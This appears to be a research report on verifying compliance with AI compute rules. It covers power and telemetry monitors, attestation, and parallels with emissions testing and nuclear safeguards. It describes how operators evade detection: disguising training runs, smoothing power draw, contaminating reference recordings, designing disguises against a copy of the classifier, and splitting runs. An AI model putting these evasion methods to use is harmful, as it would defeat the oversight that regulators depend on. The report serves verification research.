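# Verifying that operators cannot manipulate the signals used to monitor AI systems

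## What makes a monitoring signal trustworthy?

Rules on advanced AI often depend on how a developer uses its computers. The EU AI Act, for example, places extra duties on general-purpose models whose training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, and several proposed treaties would cap or register large training runs. An outsider checking compliance can seldom read the developer's code or copy its models, because both are valuable secrets. The outsider has to rely on measurements, called monitoring signals, such as electrical power, counters inside the chips, network traffic and test scores. Few governments use such signals yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom had all relied on computing figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them.

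Measuring does not by itself end the reliance on the developer. The party that runs the AI system, the operator, gains from a clean reading, and it often controls much of what lies between the computation and the outside party that must judge it, the verifier. (Some papers call the operator the "prover".)

Suppose an operator declares that a cluster of several thousand chips only answers users' questions with a finished model, but a verifier suspects that it is training a new one. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) treats this case as a statistical test. The null hypothesis is that the facility runs its declared work, and the alternative is that a training run has replaced it. The paper also distinguishes a "benign" operator, who trains without regard to the power meter, from a "concealing" one, who knows how the detector works and changes the training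 to evade it. A monitor that detects training by benign operators may be useless against concealing ones.

Serving and training differ physically. A language model is a large set of numbers, called weights. Serving, or inference, runs the user's text through the model to produce an answer, without changing the weights. A training step begins with the same calculation, the forward pass, then adds a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change, and an optimizer update, which changes them. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) estimates that the backward pass takes about twice the arithmetic of the forward pass, so training on a given amount of text uses roughly three times the energy of inference on it. Total energy alone can't reliably distinguish the two, because training on a third as much text uses about the same energy as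 inference. The verifier also needs to look for a pattern in power use. In large training runs, the chips tend to calculate together and then exchange results, which makes the whole cluster's power rise and fall about once a second. A pattern that a kind of work tends to produce is called its signature.

Most of this work runs on graphics processing units, or GPUs, and a verifier can observe a GPU in two ways. One is telemetry, the readings that the chip reports about itself. Rahman and Tajdari read nine such counters once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. The other is a side channel, a physical effect of the computation that an instrument outside the chip can measure. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a coil around the supply cables of a single GPU and sampled the current at a nominal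 rate of ten million readings a second. A meter on a whole facility's power feed would take perhaps only ten readings a second.

### From workload to verdict

Between the computation and the verifier's judgement lies a chain, and the operator may be able to interfere at every link of it.

The operator always controls the workload itself. Kimpson and colleagues group the possible ways to disguise it by what they alter: the timing of the training steps, their frequency, the shape of the power swings, the mixture with other work, or the path to the meter. All but the last leave the instruments untouched and their readings accurate. These disguises can slow training or reduce learning per unit of computation, and much of the case for monitoring depends on how large those losses are.

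The physical effect must then reach the meter. Power reaches the chips through supplies, distribution equipment and sometimes batteries, all of which belong to the operator. Energy storage between the chips and the meter can smooth the swings in power draw, and a large enough store would erase them. Grid and datacentre engineers already want to smooth the load of big training runs for reasons unrelated to secrecy, so an operator can have an innocent reason to install equipment that would hide these swings.

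A sensor's trustworthiness depends most on who owns it, but also on its specification. Software under the operator's control reads a chip's built-in sensors, whereas a verifier can install, own and seal an external meter. If each reading is an average over one second, a rise and fall that takes about one second nearly cancels out. In the model of Kimpson and colleagues, such averaging weakens the training signal relative to noise by a factor of about 100. A verifier who uses the facility's existing meter may therefore receive accurate readings from which averaging has removed the evidence of training.

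Readings then pass along a data channel, and an operator who controls it can invent readings or replay those of an authorised job while a hidden one runs. Rahman and Tajdari therefore ask for telemetry signed with a key inside the hardware and bound to a fresh random number, so that an old recording cannot pass as a new one. Such signed statements by a chip about itself are known as attestation, and whether they can withstand tampering by a hostile owner is a separate and difficult question.

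The comparison rule determines which readings are flagged. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a version in which the verifier first records the current during the declared kinds of work, to use as a reference. Software then scores each five-second window of new current by how much it differs from the reference, and flags windows that score above a threshold. If the operator secretly trains while the verifier makes the recordings, training becomes part of what counts as normal. The monitor then misses hidden training and raises no alarm on declared work, so the verifier has no sign that anything is wrong. Kimpson calls this a silent failure. A loud failure, in which declared work constantly sets off alarms, is a nuisance but easy to notice.

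The last step is the verdict, which seldom rests on a single flag. Kimpson's monitor starts an alarm only when three of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold, and someone must then decide whether to investigate. The facility-meter study excludes operators who run a decoy that mimics the rhythm of training, on the grounds that an operator concealing its activity gains nothing by creating evidence against itself. That seems right for a single reading but is less clear over months, because an operator who set off enough alarms with innocent explanations might make the verifier less willing to investigate the next one.

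An operator can also leave the monitoring signals intact and train somewhere else. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) treats unauthorised data centres and unauthorised training in known ones as separate violations, and calls for different methods against each. An operator can also split a training run into jobs small enough to escape a reporting threshold. Ansari reports a RAND calculation in which the training of the language model BLOOM, about 5.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, could in theory pass as 58 separate jobs of 10<sup>22</sup> if the threshold were above that size. Splitting used to be impractical because the chips in a training run had to exchange data constantly, but that constraint has loosened. Ansari cites start-ups that trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents, and one run, INTELLECT-1, whose sites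 synchronised only once every 38 minutes.

### Authenticity, meaning and coverage

A verifier can go wrong on three separate matters, and a remedy for one does little for the others.

A signal is authentic if it reports what the sensor measured, and the measurement was taken at the time and on the machine the verifier believes it was. Seals, signatures and verifier-owned instruments help ensure this.

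Meaning concerns the step from the reading to the activity. A signed power trace from a cluster that disguises its training is entirely authentic, and the verifier will still misread it. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, show why better instruments do not remove the problem. The power of a chip is roughly the energy per operation times the number of operations per second, plus an overhead:

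$$P(t) = r(t)\,F(t) + P_0(t).$$

Here $P$ is the power, $F$ the rate of operations, $r$ the energy used per operation and $P_0$ the overhead from sources such as idle circuits and cooling. The meter measures only $P$. The operator can influence $r$ through the number format, the data values, the data's location in memory and the voltage, and can influence $P_0$ through fans and idle states. A low rate of operations that each use a lot of energy can therefore draw the same power as a high rate of operations that each use little. Their analysis assumes a perfect meter, so the ambiguity comes from the physics, not from measurement error. It also assumes that the declared work ran, which a power meter cannot confirm.

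A signal can also be mistaken for evidence of activity that isn't happening. The line-tracking detector in the facility study tests for any steady rhythm in the power, so other machinery with a similar cycle will set it off. A cause that imitates or masks the signature is called a confound.

Coverage concerns what no sensor measures, such as activity in a second building, on machines rented abroad, or in the hours before a meter was installed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into subgoals that expose such gaps. The verifier has to establish that declared models and outputs came about as the operator claims, that they have the properties the rules require, that known data centres have no unexplained use, and that no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips exist. A rational violator targets the subgoal with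 the lowest chance of detection, so the regime is about as strong as its weakest part. Baker and colleagues add that a violator could also spread violations over several subgoals, each too small to notice, and the weakest-part rule does not account for their combined effect.

Good sensors help least with coverage, which is whether monitoring reaches every relevant site. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking chips from the factory onwards to searching for secret buildings, partly because distributed training lets many sites act as one. They think verifiers may have to monitor even fairly small data centres, and give 5,000 chips as an example of a small-to-medium site. Harack, Trager and colleagues reach a similar position in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They make the deliberately pessimistic assumption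 that decentralised training works with minimal losses, and ask which agreements would still be viable.

### What different operators control

How much of the chain an operator can reach depends on what kind of operator it is. Rahman and Tajdari distinguish a cloud tenant from a hardware operator. The tenant rents GPU time and controls only its own programs, so the cloud company, which runs the underlying system, can take readings that the tenant cannot tamper with. The hardware operator owns or runs the machines and controls all the software on them, including the software that reports telemetry. If a cloud company colludes with its tenant, the outside verifier is in effect dealing with a hardware operator, regardless of their contract.

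A state adds laboratories, time and influence over suppliers. The table sets the three against the chain.

| What the operator might change | Cloud tenant | Hardware owner | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload and its schedule | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Power path between chip and meter | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chip's own sensors and the software that reads them | No | Yes, unless the hardware prevents it | Yes, chip by chip or through the supply chain |
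| Meter that the verifier owns | No | Not if the seals hold | Possibly, but seals should show traces |
| Reference recordings | Only through its own jobs | Yes, if the verifier makes them on the owner's machines | Yes, in the same way |
| Use of unmonitored machines | Other cloud companies | Its other sites, or rented ones | Undeclared data centres and chips |

Chip makers designed many of their security protections to keep outsiders out and to separate the customers of a shared cloud from one another. Compliance monitoring needs protection against the hardware's owner instead. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points out that the users themselves may be the attackers, with physical access to the GPUs and possibly a large economic or military advantage to gain.

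Ansari argues that defences against states should aim for tamper evidence, as in nuclear inspections, which is a more modest standard than "tamper-proof". A state may succeed in attacking its own chips, but the attack should leave evidence that inspectors can find if they are able to visit and examine the chips. Specialised laboratories can open a chip, probe it and even edit its circuits, but doing this to thousands of chips one at a time is economically implausible. A backdoor inserted during design or manufacturing is the more serious threat because it spreads through an entire production run.

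### Detection rates and operators who adapt

Two numbers describe how well a monitor performs: the detection rate, which is the share of prohibited work it flags, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of permitted work it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging work raises both, so each is hard to interpret without the other.

The number of false alarms also depends on how often the test is run. In the facility study, Kimpson and colleagues usually set the false-alarm rate at 1 per cent for each five-minute window. A day has 288 such windows, so a single meter would produce about three false alarms a day even if the operator were honest. A verifier responsible for a hundred sites would have to combine windows or set a much stricter threshold before sending anyone to investigate.

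Plain accuracy, the share of all cases that the monitor classifies correctly, is a misleading measure. If only 1 window in 100 contains training, a monitor that never flags anything is 99 per cent accurate. Even a balanced test misleads if nobody tried to disguise the work in it, because the result is an average over the workloads that the researchers happened to collect. An operator trying to conceal training looks for the kind that the monitor handles worst and runs that kind every time.

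Rahman and Tajdari trained their first classifier only on undisguised workloads, and it reached 97.6 per cent accuracy on new workloads that were also undisguised. They then tested it against a first round of disguises, which only manipulated how busy the GPU appeared, and its success rate ranged from 6 to 96 per cent depending on the disguise. After retraining on those disguises, the classifier could detect them again. The researchers then devised new ones, and continued this process for five rounds in all.

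A fairer test leaves one family of disguises out of the training data and measures detection on that family alone. Rahman and Tajdari did this, as did Gargiulo and Kulp. The test is closer to the position of a verifier facing an uncatalogued disguise, though it still covers only disguises the researchers thought of. Gargiulo and Kulp say that their four strategies are not a comprehensive evaluation, and Kimpson did not test an operator who tunes the disguise against the detector. The lowest detection rate in any published test of a monitor is therefore an upper limit on its worst-case rate, because testing another feasible disguise could lower that figure but never raise it.

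## How have other fields stopped inspected parties from faking readings?

Car makers and nuclear states have long had reasons to distort the readings that inspectors take. Vehicle regulators learned that a test can fail badly when the tested party knows exactly what the test looks like. Nuclear inspectors expected deception from the start and developed many of the methods that proposals for monitoring AI now borrow.

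### Volkswagen and the test its cars could recognise

The United States limits how much nitrogen oxide (NOx), a group of harmful gases, a new car may emit. A manufacturer can't sell a model without a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). To get one, the manufacturer must submit the results of a standard test in which the car runs on a dynamometer (a kind of treadmill) through a fixed, published sequence of speeds. It must also describe and justify any part of the design that changes how the emission controls work in particular conditions.

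In a statement of facts agreed with the US Department of Justice in 2017, Volkswagen admitted to defeating this test. Around 2006, its supervisors realised that the company could not build a diesel engine that would both meet a stricter limit and sell well. Engineers then wrote software that recognised the test's published speed sequence. The car met the limit during a test, but on the road it switched to a mode with much weaker controls, sometimes emitting 35 times as much NOx as the rules allowed. The laboratory's instruments worked correctly and the readings were authentic, but they came from a mode that the car used mainly for tests.

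Volkswagen wanted to avoid the clean mode because it had drawbacks. In the larger engines, it used more of a urea solution that breaks down NOx, and a bigger tank would have shrunk the boot. In 2012 parts began to fail in customers' cars, and engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on ordinary roads, which put extra strain on the parts. They improved the test detection by adding the angle of the steering wheel, since nobody turns the wheel during a dynamometer test. Volkswagen later installed this change during maintenance in cars it had already sold, and told regulators that the update was an improvement.

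Outsiders found the discrepancy between laboratory and road emissions by testing cars on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, hired West Virginia University to put portable analysers in three diesel cars. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports results from five routes in California. Two of the cars were Volkswagens, and they exceeded the NOx limit by factors of 15 to 35 and 5 to 20. The third car met the limit except on a hilly route, where it exceeded it by a factor of about ten. On a dynamometer in California's own laboratory, the two Volkswagens emitted 0.022 and 0.016 grams of NOx per kilometre, about half the limit or less.

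Road tests include confounds that a laboratory removes, such as hills, traffic and the driver's habits. Daniel Carder, one of the researchers, told WVU Today that road emissions three to four times the laboratory result would not have surprised him (*WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges*, 2017). The worst results were far outside that range. Cold engines could not explain them, because the road tests began with warm engines, which usually emit less. The project was also cheap by a regulator's standards, with an award of about $69,000 (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016).

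Still, results from three cars could not prove fraud, and Thompson and colleagues limited their conclusions to those vehicles. Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014. For more than a year, the company gave regulators false explanations and supposed fixes, while the regulators ran more tests and asked increasingly specific questions. The EPA issued its first notice of violation in September 2015. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the violations involved about 590,000 vehicles, and the company agreed to a $2.8 billion criminal penalty. Some engineers, backed by their supervisors, had objected to the software as early as 2006, but the head of engine development decided to keep it and told them, in effect, not to get caught. If employees had had a protected way to report the software to the regulator, the scheme might have ended years earlier. Baker and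 colleagues include whistleblower programmes among their layers of AI verification for similar reasons.

### How the testing rules changed

A week after its first notice, the EPA announced that it would screen cars for defeat devices, the legal term for such software. The European Union was already preparing an on-road test, which became mandatory for new types of car in September 2017. According to DieselNet's *EU*, a technical guide to the rules, a car could at first emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road. Later stages cut the factor to 1.43 and then to 1.10.

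These factors involve the same trade-off as a monitor's alarm threshold. Portable analysers are less precise than laboratory ones, so a strict limit would fail some compliant cars, but every allowance for error also lets a manufacturer's cars pollute more. The first factor was also generous so that manufacturers could adapt gradually, according to the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/646* (2016).

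Manufacturers could also tune an engine to pass an on-road test, because a trip counts only within set ranges of temperature, altitude, speed and acceleration, as ICCT's *Changes to the Motor Vehicle Type-Approval System in the European Union* (2018) explains. The same publication describes a dispute in which German authorities claimed that some Fiat-Chrysler cars shut off their exhaust treatment after 22 minutes, when the European laboratory test of the time lasted just under 20. Italy, which had approved the cars, declined to act.

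The EU therefore also changed who tests cars and when. From September 2020, each member state had to test cars already on the market, through an authority independent of the one that approves new models. Regulators gained access to vehicle software, and third parties could commission checks from accredited laboratories. However, member states must run only one test for every 40,000 new vehicles, and a fifth of those tests must cover emissions, which amounts to one emissions test per 200,000 vehicles. Parliament and the member states also rejected a proposal to stop manufacturers from paying the testing companies directly.

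The next set of rules, Euro 7, applies to new types of cars and vans from 29 November 2026, according to the European Parliament. It covers on-board monitoring systems and, according to the text at EU Monitor, security measures against tampering. Monitoring every car continuously would remove the special test that software could recognise. But the manufacturer builds the car that contains the sensors, so the regulator has to ask whether it can trust the sensors.

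### Seals, cameras and shared instruments

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. A state first declares how much material it holds and where, and inspectors count containers and measure samples. Between visits, seals and cameras help ensure that the inspectors' earlier findings still hold, which inspectors call continuity of knowledge.

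A seal is meant to reveal that a container has been opened, not to prevent it. In the metal seal that the agency used for decades, a wire passes through the closure and ends inside a small cap. The inside of the cap has a unique pattern of marks, which the agency records before using the seal. An inspector later removes the seal and sends it to headquarters, where staff compare the marks with the record. Inspectors can make this comparison on site with some fibre-optic seals, and electronic seals log the time of each opening. An intact seal is evidence only that one closure stayed shut, so inspectors must also check the rest of the container for holes.

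Surveillance cameras sit in tamper-indicating housings and take pictures at intervals shorter than the time someone would need to move the material. They sign their images cryptographically, so a host who controls the cable can't substitute old pictures unnoticed. If a camera fails or the lights go out, the inspectors may have to measure the material again. This rule exposes failures that might otherwise go unnoticed and gives the host a reason to keep the camera working.

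Duplicate equipment is expensive, so the IAEA shares some instruments with plant operators and with Euratom, the EU's safeguards inspectorate. Sharing is acceptable only if the IAEA can still reach an independent conclusion. To do that, it needs its own copy of the data, preferably taken close to the sensor, and a way to check that its partner has not altered the data.

### Authentication, certification and random selection

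Warheads pose a harder problem because the object itself is secret, so an instrument used near one has to satisfy both the inspector and the host. Authentication is the inspector's confidence that the equipment reads accurately and has, for instance, no hidden switch that makes every object pass. Certification is the host's confidence that the equipment leaks no secrets.

The inspector's need to trust the readings conflicts with the host's need to protect its secrets. Extra data outputs, diagnostic tools and time alone with the device help the inspector check it, but the host sees each as a possible leak. The host is reassured by removing outputs, replacing parts and keeping the device in its own custody, all of which give it chances to alter the readings. The conflict is sharpest after a measurement, when the device may hold secrets. The host then won't let it leave, so the inspector can't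 take apart the device that most needs checking.

Random selection is a way around this. One side supplies several identical devices, and the other chooses at random which to take apart and which to use. Suppose the host supplies $n$ devices and has altered $k$ of them, and the inspector dismantles $m$. If dismantling always reveals an alteration, the chance of catching at least one altered device is

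$$P = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-k}{m}}{\binom{n}{m}}.$$

If the inspector picks $m$ devices at random to dismantle, the chance that all of them are sound is the number of ways to pick $m$ sound devices divided by the number of ways to pick any $m$ devices. If the host has altered two of ten devices and the inspector dismantles five, that chance is 56/252, so the inspector catches the host 78 per cent of the time.

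Avoiding detection isn't enough for the host, because the altered device also has to be the one in use. If the inspector picks one of the remaining devices at random, the chance that the host's plan works is the chance of escape multiplied by $k/(n-m)$. For ten devices with five dismantled, the results are:

| Altered devices | Inspector finds one | Altered device goes into use undetected |
|---|---|---|
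| 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | 78% | 9% |
| 3 | 92% | 5% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 0.4% |

The host does best by altering a single device. Its chance of success is then exactly $1/n$, however many devices the inspector dismantles, because the device in use is in effect drawn at random from the whole batch. Dismantling more devices raises the chance of catching the host, but only a larger batch lowers the host's chance of success. Repetition also helps the inspector, since a host who alters one device in each of five such batches has about a 3 per cent chance of escaping detection every time.

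The calculation depends on how reliably the examination finds alterations. If dismantling reveals an alteration only half the time, the 50 per cent in the first row falls to 25. The host must also be unable to predict the draw, and the chosen device must be sealed or constantly watched from the draw until it is used. The host can use the same method to protect itself, by taking apart randomly chosen devices from the inspector to look for hidden recorders.

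### Recognising a warhead without learning its design

A state required by treaty to dismantle warheads could present fakes and keep the real ones. Inspectors could detect the fakes by measuring the radiation that plutonium or uranium gives off, but a detailed measurement would reveal secrets of the warhead's design.

An information barrier keeps the detailed measurement inside the instrument. Electronics behind the barrier analyse the radiation, and the inspector sees only a result such as a green or red light. Designers prefer simple components with little memory, since both sides have to understand every part. The barrier also makes authentication harder, because the inspector can't check the result against the raw data.

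Inspectors can get the result by either of two methods. The attribute method checks general properties that both sides have agreed to disclose. In the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed tests for whether a container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade and whether its mass exceeded an agreed minimum. These tests need no reference warhead, but any object with enough weapons-grade plutonium passes, even if it was never part of a weapon.

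The template method compares each object with a recorded measurement of a warhead of the same type. A crude fake is much less likely to match. However, the recording is secret, so it must stay under joint control. The comparison is also worthless if the warhead used for the recording was a fake, because copies of that fake would match. A verifier of AI workloads faces a similar risk with the reference recordings discussed later.

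Radiation readings cannot fully settle whether the reference warhead is real, because the inspector has no warhead known to be genuine to compare it with. The best evidence is where the warhead came from. Inspectors could choose a deployed missile at random and at short notice, watch the host remove a warhead, and keep it under seal until the measurement. A state that wanted to plant a fake would have to put fakes on many of its missiles, which would weaken its own deterrent. Attribute tests and comparisons among several warheads chosen this way would add evidence, but a state willing to give up a few real warheads could still supply genuine references and try to cheat later.

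In 2014, Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a way to compare warheads without recording secret design information. The host secretly preloads two sets of neutron detectors, each with the complement of the pattern it expects from a real warhead. The inspector then randomly decides which set to use on the reference warhead and which on the object under test. If both are real, each preload and measurement add up to the same featureless total, so the inspector learns nothing about the design. A host could preload one set to compensate for a fake, but half the time that set would be used on the reference and show a mismatch. The method still requires a genuine reference warhead.

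### Which of these conditions hold for AI?

AI verifiers can copy the correction to the Volkswagen test fairly directly by measuring ordinary operation with their own instruments, at times the operator doesn't choose. Random selection may work even better for AI than for arms control, because verifiers could draw from large batches of mass-produced chips and monitoring devices. But it offers little protection against a flaw that a supplier has put into every unit and examiners can't find. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems for chip-based verification, and they consider checking a scanned chip against its published design an open research problem.

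Secrecy creates a similar conflict in both fields. Harack and colleagues assume that intelligence agencies and armed forces will use AI for sensitive work, so the transparency needed to show compliance may make a state less secure. They propose a data centre, verified by both sides, where programs could examine secret models and data without disclosing them. The data centre would act as a much larger information barrier, and its complexity would make it harder to authenticate than a box with two lights.

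Physics helps nuclear inspectors more than it helps AI inspectors. Plutonium emits radiation whatever its owner does, although the owner can shield it. Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, notes that AI algorithms leave no obvious visible markers. Heavy computation draws power, but an operator has considerable freedom to change the pattern of power use. Nuclear material can also be counted, and moving it leaves a shortage. An operator can copy a model without removing anything, so material accountancy is a closer fit for chips than for the models that run on them.

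AI systems probably differ most from warheads in how quickly they can change. A warhead design may remain in service for decades, so a good template stays useful for a long time. An operator can replace software on thousands of machines in minutes, and Volkswagen's maintenance update shows that even a certified product can change after inspection. Mittelsteadt suggests recording a cryptographic hash of the inspected code, which would make any later change detectable. Warhead inspectors have no equally exact way to identify an object. But the hash only identifies a file, so the verifier still has to establish that the chips are running that file.

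Faster change also shortens the time in which detection is useful. Mittelsteadt quotes Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who argued that verification should reveal a militarily significant violation early enough for an effective response. The IAEA applies a similar idea to material that a state could quickly turn into a bomb, such as separated plutonium, and aims to detect its diversion within about a month. Large training runs can last for months, so a monitor that takes several weeks to detect a violation with confidence might still be in time. It would be too slow if an operator ran a prohibited, already trained model for a single day. To catch that, the verifier would need controls on the chips or evidence recorded while they run.

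## Can readings reported by the AI chips themselves be trusted?

The cheapest way to learn what an AI chip is doing is to use the chip's own readings. Every recent NVIDIA GPU keeps counters of its power, temperature and activity, and a software tool called the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML) reads them without slowing the work. A verifier would need no new instruments, and the counters reveal nothing of a model's weights or a customer's text. But the operator owns both the chip and the computer through which every reading passes. There is good evidence that genuine readings can reveal training, but much less evidence that a verifier could tell genuine readings from forged ones.

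### How well genuine counters reveal training

Rahman and Tajdari recorded their nine counters during 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop chip to the large B200. Of these runs, 867 trained a model, and the researchers disguised the training in 421 of them. Another 352 ran inference. The remaining 185 ran other work, such as scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering, or left the GPU idle.

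Software cut each recording into 30-second windows and computed 166 features of each, such as the average power and how closely the power at one moment resembled the power a few seconds earlier. A random forest, made up of 400 decision trees, then classified the windows. Each tree was trained on a different random sample of the data and classified a window by applying a series of yes-or-no tests to its features. The forest combined the trees' results.

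A simpler rule, based only on how much arithmetic the chip does for each byte it moves to or from memory, would have failed to distinguish training from other work. Training tends to have a characteristic ratio, but 101 of the 286 kinds of non-training work the researchers tried on an H100 GPU fell within the range typical of training. Training and other work differ mostly in how the readings change over time.

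The forest classified 98.2 per cent of windows correctly. It detected 98.9 per cent of training and raised false alarms on 3.1 per cent of other work. That false-alarm rate is high for continuous use, since a GPU doing only permitted work would set off about 88 alarms a day. Combining windows or setting a stricter threshold would reduce false alarms, but would also make short bursts of training easier to miss.

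The classifier also has to work on chips that the verifier has never recorded. The researchers tested this by training it on eight GPU models and testing it on a ninth, repeating the process for each of the nine. Accuracy was 100 per cent for every model except the B200, where it was above 99 per cent. Training on a single model worked less well. A classifier trained only on a laptop or desktop GPU often scored below 50 per cent on datacentre chips, which is worse than guessing. A verifier therefore needs recordings from a range of chips, but perhaps not from every type. These figures are for workloads that nobody had tried to disguise, running on NVIDIA GPUs released since 2020, and they may not hold for chips from Google, AMD or Huawei.

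### Disguises that the classifier has not seen

The 98.2 per cent figure is for a classifier trained on other runs of the same disguises. The researchers also ran the fairer test described earlier, leaving out each of 20 families of disguise in turn. The table shows the results by round, alongside those of the previous round's classifier. Once a classifier had trained on a family, it detected that family every time.

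| Round | Class of disguise | Detected by the previous classifier | Detected after retraining, with the family left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing how busy the GPU appears | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Using less memory, or imitating other work | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Mixing training into inference | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4 | Combined disguises on one GPU | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4 | Spreading training over several GPUs | 71–100% | 100% |
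| 5 | Disguises designed with a copy of the classifier | 6–100% | 43–87% |

The results for multiple GPUs matter most for rules on large models. All four multi-GPU families had detection rates of at least 99.6 per cent. The constant exchange of results between chips leaves traces on each chip. The nine counters do not measure traffic on the direct links between GPUs, so the classifier presumably detects this traffic through its effects on power and activity. However, the largest test used eight GPUs in one machine, and the researchers wrote all their disguises in a standard programming framework. An operator with thousands of chips and engineers who can rewrite the lowest-level code might disguise its work better.

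In the last round, the researchers playing the evader could examine the classifier's internal workings. The two families from this round had average detection rates of 87 and 43 per cent. The lower figure was for low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adjusts an existing model by training a small set of added numbers without changing the original weights. Enforcing a cap on large training runs may not require detecting such light training, but enforcing a rule against altering an approved model would.

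Rahman and Tajdari call this round a "disaster scenario", comparable to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing its detector. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *whitebox evasion is the baseline for gpu workload*, objects that under a treaty no one would need to steal it. States that distrust each other would insist on inspecting any detector used against them, so each would have a copy from the start. That seems right for treaties, and it makes 43 to 87 per cent a better guide to the detector's performance than 98.2 per cent. A domestic regulator could try to keep its detector secret, but it would have to plan for leaks.

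The reply suggests publishing the detector but keeping the times and samples of each audit secret. Secret timing would catch an operator who trains only when nobody is measuring, but it would do little against one who disguises the training all the time. Adding up flags over many hours might help more if the detector's misses were scattered through each run. But if one version of a disguise escaped detection in almost every window, longer observation would add nothing.

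Rahman and Tajdari argue that the remaining ways to hide training waste so much computation that they make no economic sense for the largest models. They leave to future work the question of how much performance an operator with a copy of the detector would lose by hiding training. The reply points out that an operator whose motives are not economic may accept the expense and the delay.

### Three conditions for believing the counters

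All these results assume that the chips' readings are genuine. The researchers checked the GPU power counter in one desktop computer by plugging the computer into a metered socket and making 49 runs. In ordinary work, power at the wall rose by about 0.97 watts for each extra watt that the GPU reported. The meter also captured the power used by the rest of the computer, which the GPU's counters could not measure. In several disguised runs, this was 180 to 230 watts, compared with 68 to 80 in ordinary AI and scientific work, because the disguise kept the main processor busy. A meter that the verifier owns can therefore provide additional evidence as well as check the chip's readings.

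This test showed that the counter is accurate when nobody interferes with it. It did not test forgery, which requires no skill in disguising workloads. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) warn in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that anyone with full control of the host, the computer containing the GPU, can reset, forge or suppress the GPU's counters.

Rahman and Tajdari set three conditions for using their classifier against a hardware owner. The monitor must read the counters through a tamper-resistant path, or the operator's software could return false values. The channel to the verifier must carry the hardware signatures already described. The verifier also needs proof that the monitoring program is the approved one, because an operator could otherwise install a version of the classifier that labels everything as inference.

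The researchers built none of these protections, though some of the parts exist. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* says that certain mechanisms might need only changes to firmware or drivers, the software closest to the hardware, because they could use security features already on the chips. But according to the LessWrong reply, these features do not yet protect the path telemetry takes on NVIDIA's GPUs.

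### How a chip attests to its software

The second and third conditions both depend on remote attestation, in which the chip signs statements about itself. It works in five steps.

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a unique secret key and signs a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to check a signature, but only the secret key can make one.
2. When the machine starts, a small program in permanent memory runs first. Before passing control to the next program, it computes that program's hash and adds it to a protected register. Each later stage does the same for its successor. This is measured boot.
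3. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
4. The chip puts the nonce, the register's value and its firmware version into a report, and signs the report with its own key or one that its own key certifies.
5. The verifier checks the signature, traces the certificates back to the manufacturer, looks for its nonce and compares the measurement with the value expected from approved software.

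In step 2, the register combines each new hash with its old value. If $H$ is the hash function and $c$ the next program, then

$$R_{\text{new}} = H\big(R_{\text{old}} \,\|\, H(c)\big),$$

where $\|$ means joining two pieces of data end to end. A program can add to the register but can't set it to a value of its choice, so a malicious program that starts late in the sequence cannot erase the record of its own loading. Measured boot only keeps this record. A separate feature, secure boot, refuses to start software that lacks an approved signature.

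Checking a report achieves little unless something depends on the result. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that writes many of these standards, recommends in *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) that the verifier be able to grant or withhold privileges. Under an AI rule, a failed check might lead to an inspection or a suspended licence.

The nonce protects against replay because the operator cannot have saved a report containing a number that did not yet exist. Who creates and checks that number also matters. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, published by the internet's main standards body, the IETF, separates the party that appraises the evidence from the "relying party" that acts on the result. For example, a regulator might rely on a specialist firm's appraisal. Under the IETF's draft standard *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Cert* (2026), the relying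 party can either create the nonce and pass it to the appraiser, or find the nonce in the appraiser's result and check it itself. Either way, the regulator does not have to take the report's freshness entirely on trust.

Telemetry needs repeated protection because a report describes one moment, while the readings continue for months. The chip can sign each batch of readings together with a recent nonce and a serial number, which lets the verifier detect old, missing or reordered batches. The verifier must treat a gap as a failure. If it accepts gaps as network trouble, the operator can cut the connection whenever it trains a model.

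### What a valid report leaves unproved

A valid report shows that someone holding a certified key signed a particular measurement after the verifier sent its nonce. This is far from enough to show that the datacentre is not training a model.

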